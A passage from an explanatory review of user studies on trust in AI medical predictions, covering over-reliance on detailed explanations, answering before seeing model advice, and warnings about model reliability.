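Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3%). On average, they trusted it more than the first group did and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups. Both groups that saw extra information rated the model as fairer with respect to race. In the first group, 12 of 28 participants noted a possible problem with race or gender.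 Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody in any group completely worked out the model's rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model, so the result is not evidence against attributions, and an accurate one might have helped. The result shows that satisfaction with an explanation is a poor test of its value, since participants liked the most detailed display best. It is also a reason to be careful about what appears beside an attribution. The experiment can't show which details persuaded participants, because the researchers added several at once.

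### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users may be less likely to follow a wrong prediction if they first commit to their own answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which committing first reduced over-reliance, even when people saw explanations.

Xu and colleagues varied when participants saw the advice in both skin experiments. Half the participants answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. The others saw the advice first, answered, then answered again with the advice hidden. By the second answer, both groups had seen the same information and were about equally accurate.

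The order may still have changed how people used the advice. When the advice came first, the share of participants labelled deferential was about eight percentage points higher among lay people, although this could be due to chance, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw written explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias that affected even physicians. But the deferential label has the same weakness here as in the comparison with students, and the equal final accuracy suggests that the order mattered less than the article implies.

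Deciding before seeing the model's prediction also doesn't prevent mistakes. All the neurosurgeons did this, and they still changed eight correct answers to wrong ones. The clearest advantage of deciding first may be that it leaves a record of the doctor's initial judgment, so a hospital can check whether the model's advice is improving her decisions.

### Stating the model's limits

Another remedy is to tell users when a model is likely to fail. Information about performance affects trust. The neurosurgeons' average trust in their model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and explanations on the 25 scans. But users can't tell from a single accuracy figure which predictions to doubt.

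Ventura and colleagues tried to give more specific warnings. They recruited 418 people in the UK to judge a model's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those in the training data. The heat map used Integrated Gradients, not SHAP.

Each participant received one of five introductions. Some saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction and the heat map, even though the lesion was the same.

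Only the fifth introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance. The set of images they saw affected this match much more than the introduction did. Participants also had trouble distinguishing between how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be.

The study measured these judgments, not medical decisions, so it can't show whether people who knew about the model's limits would have rejected more of its mistakes. It also can't show whether the heat map helped, because everyone saw it. Judgments did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, but the participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they couldn't check which predictions were wrong.
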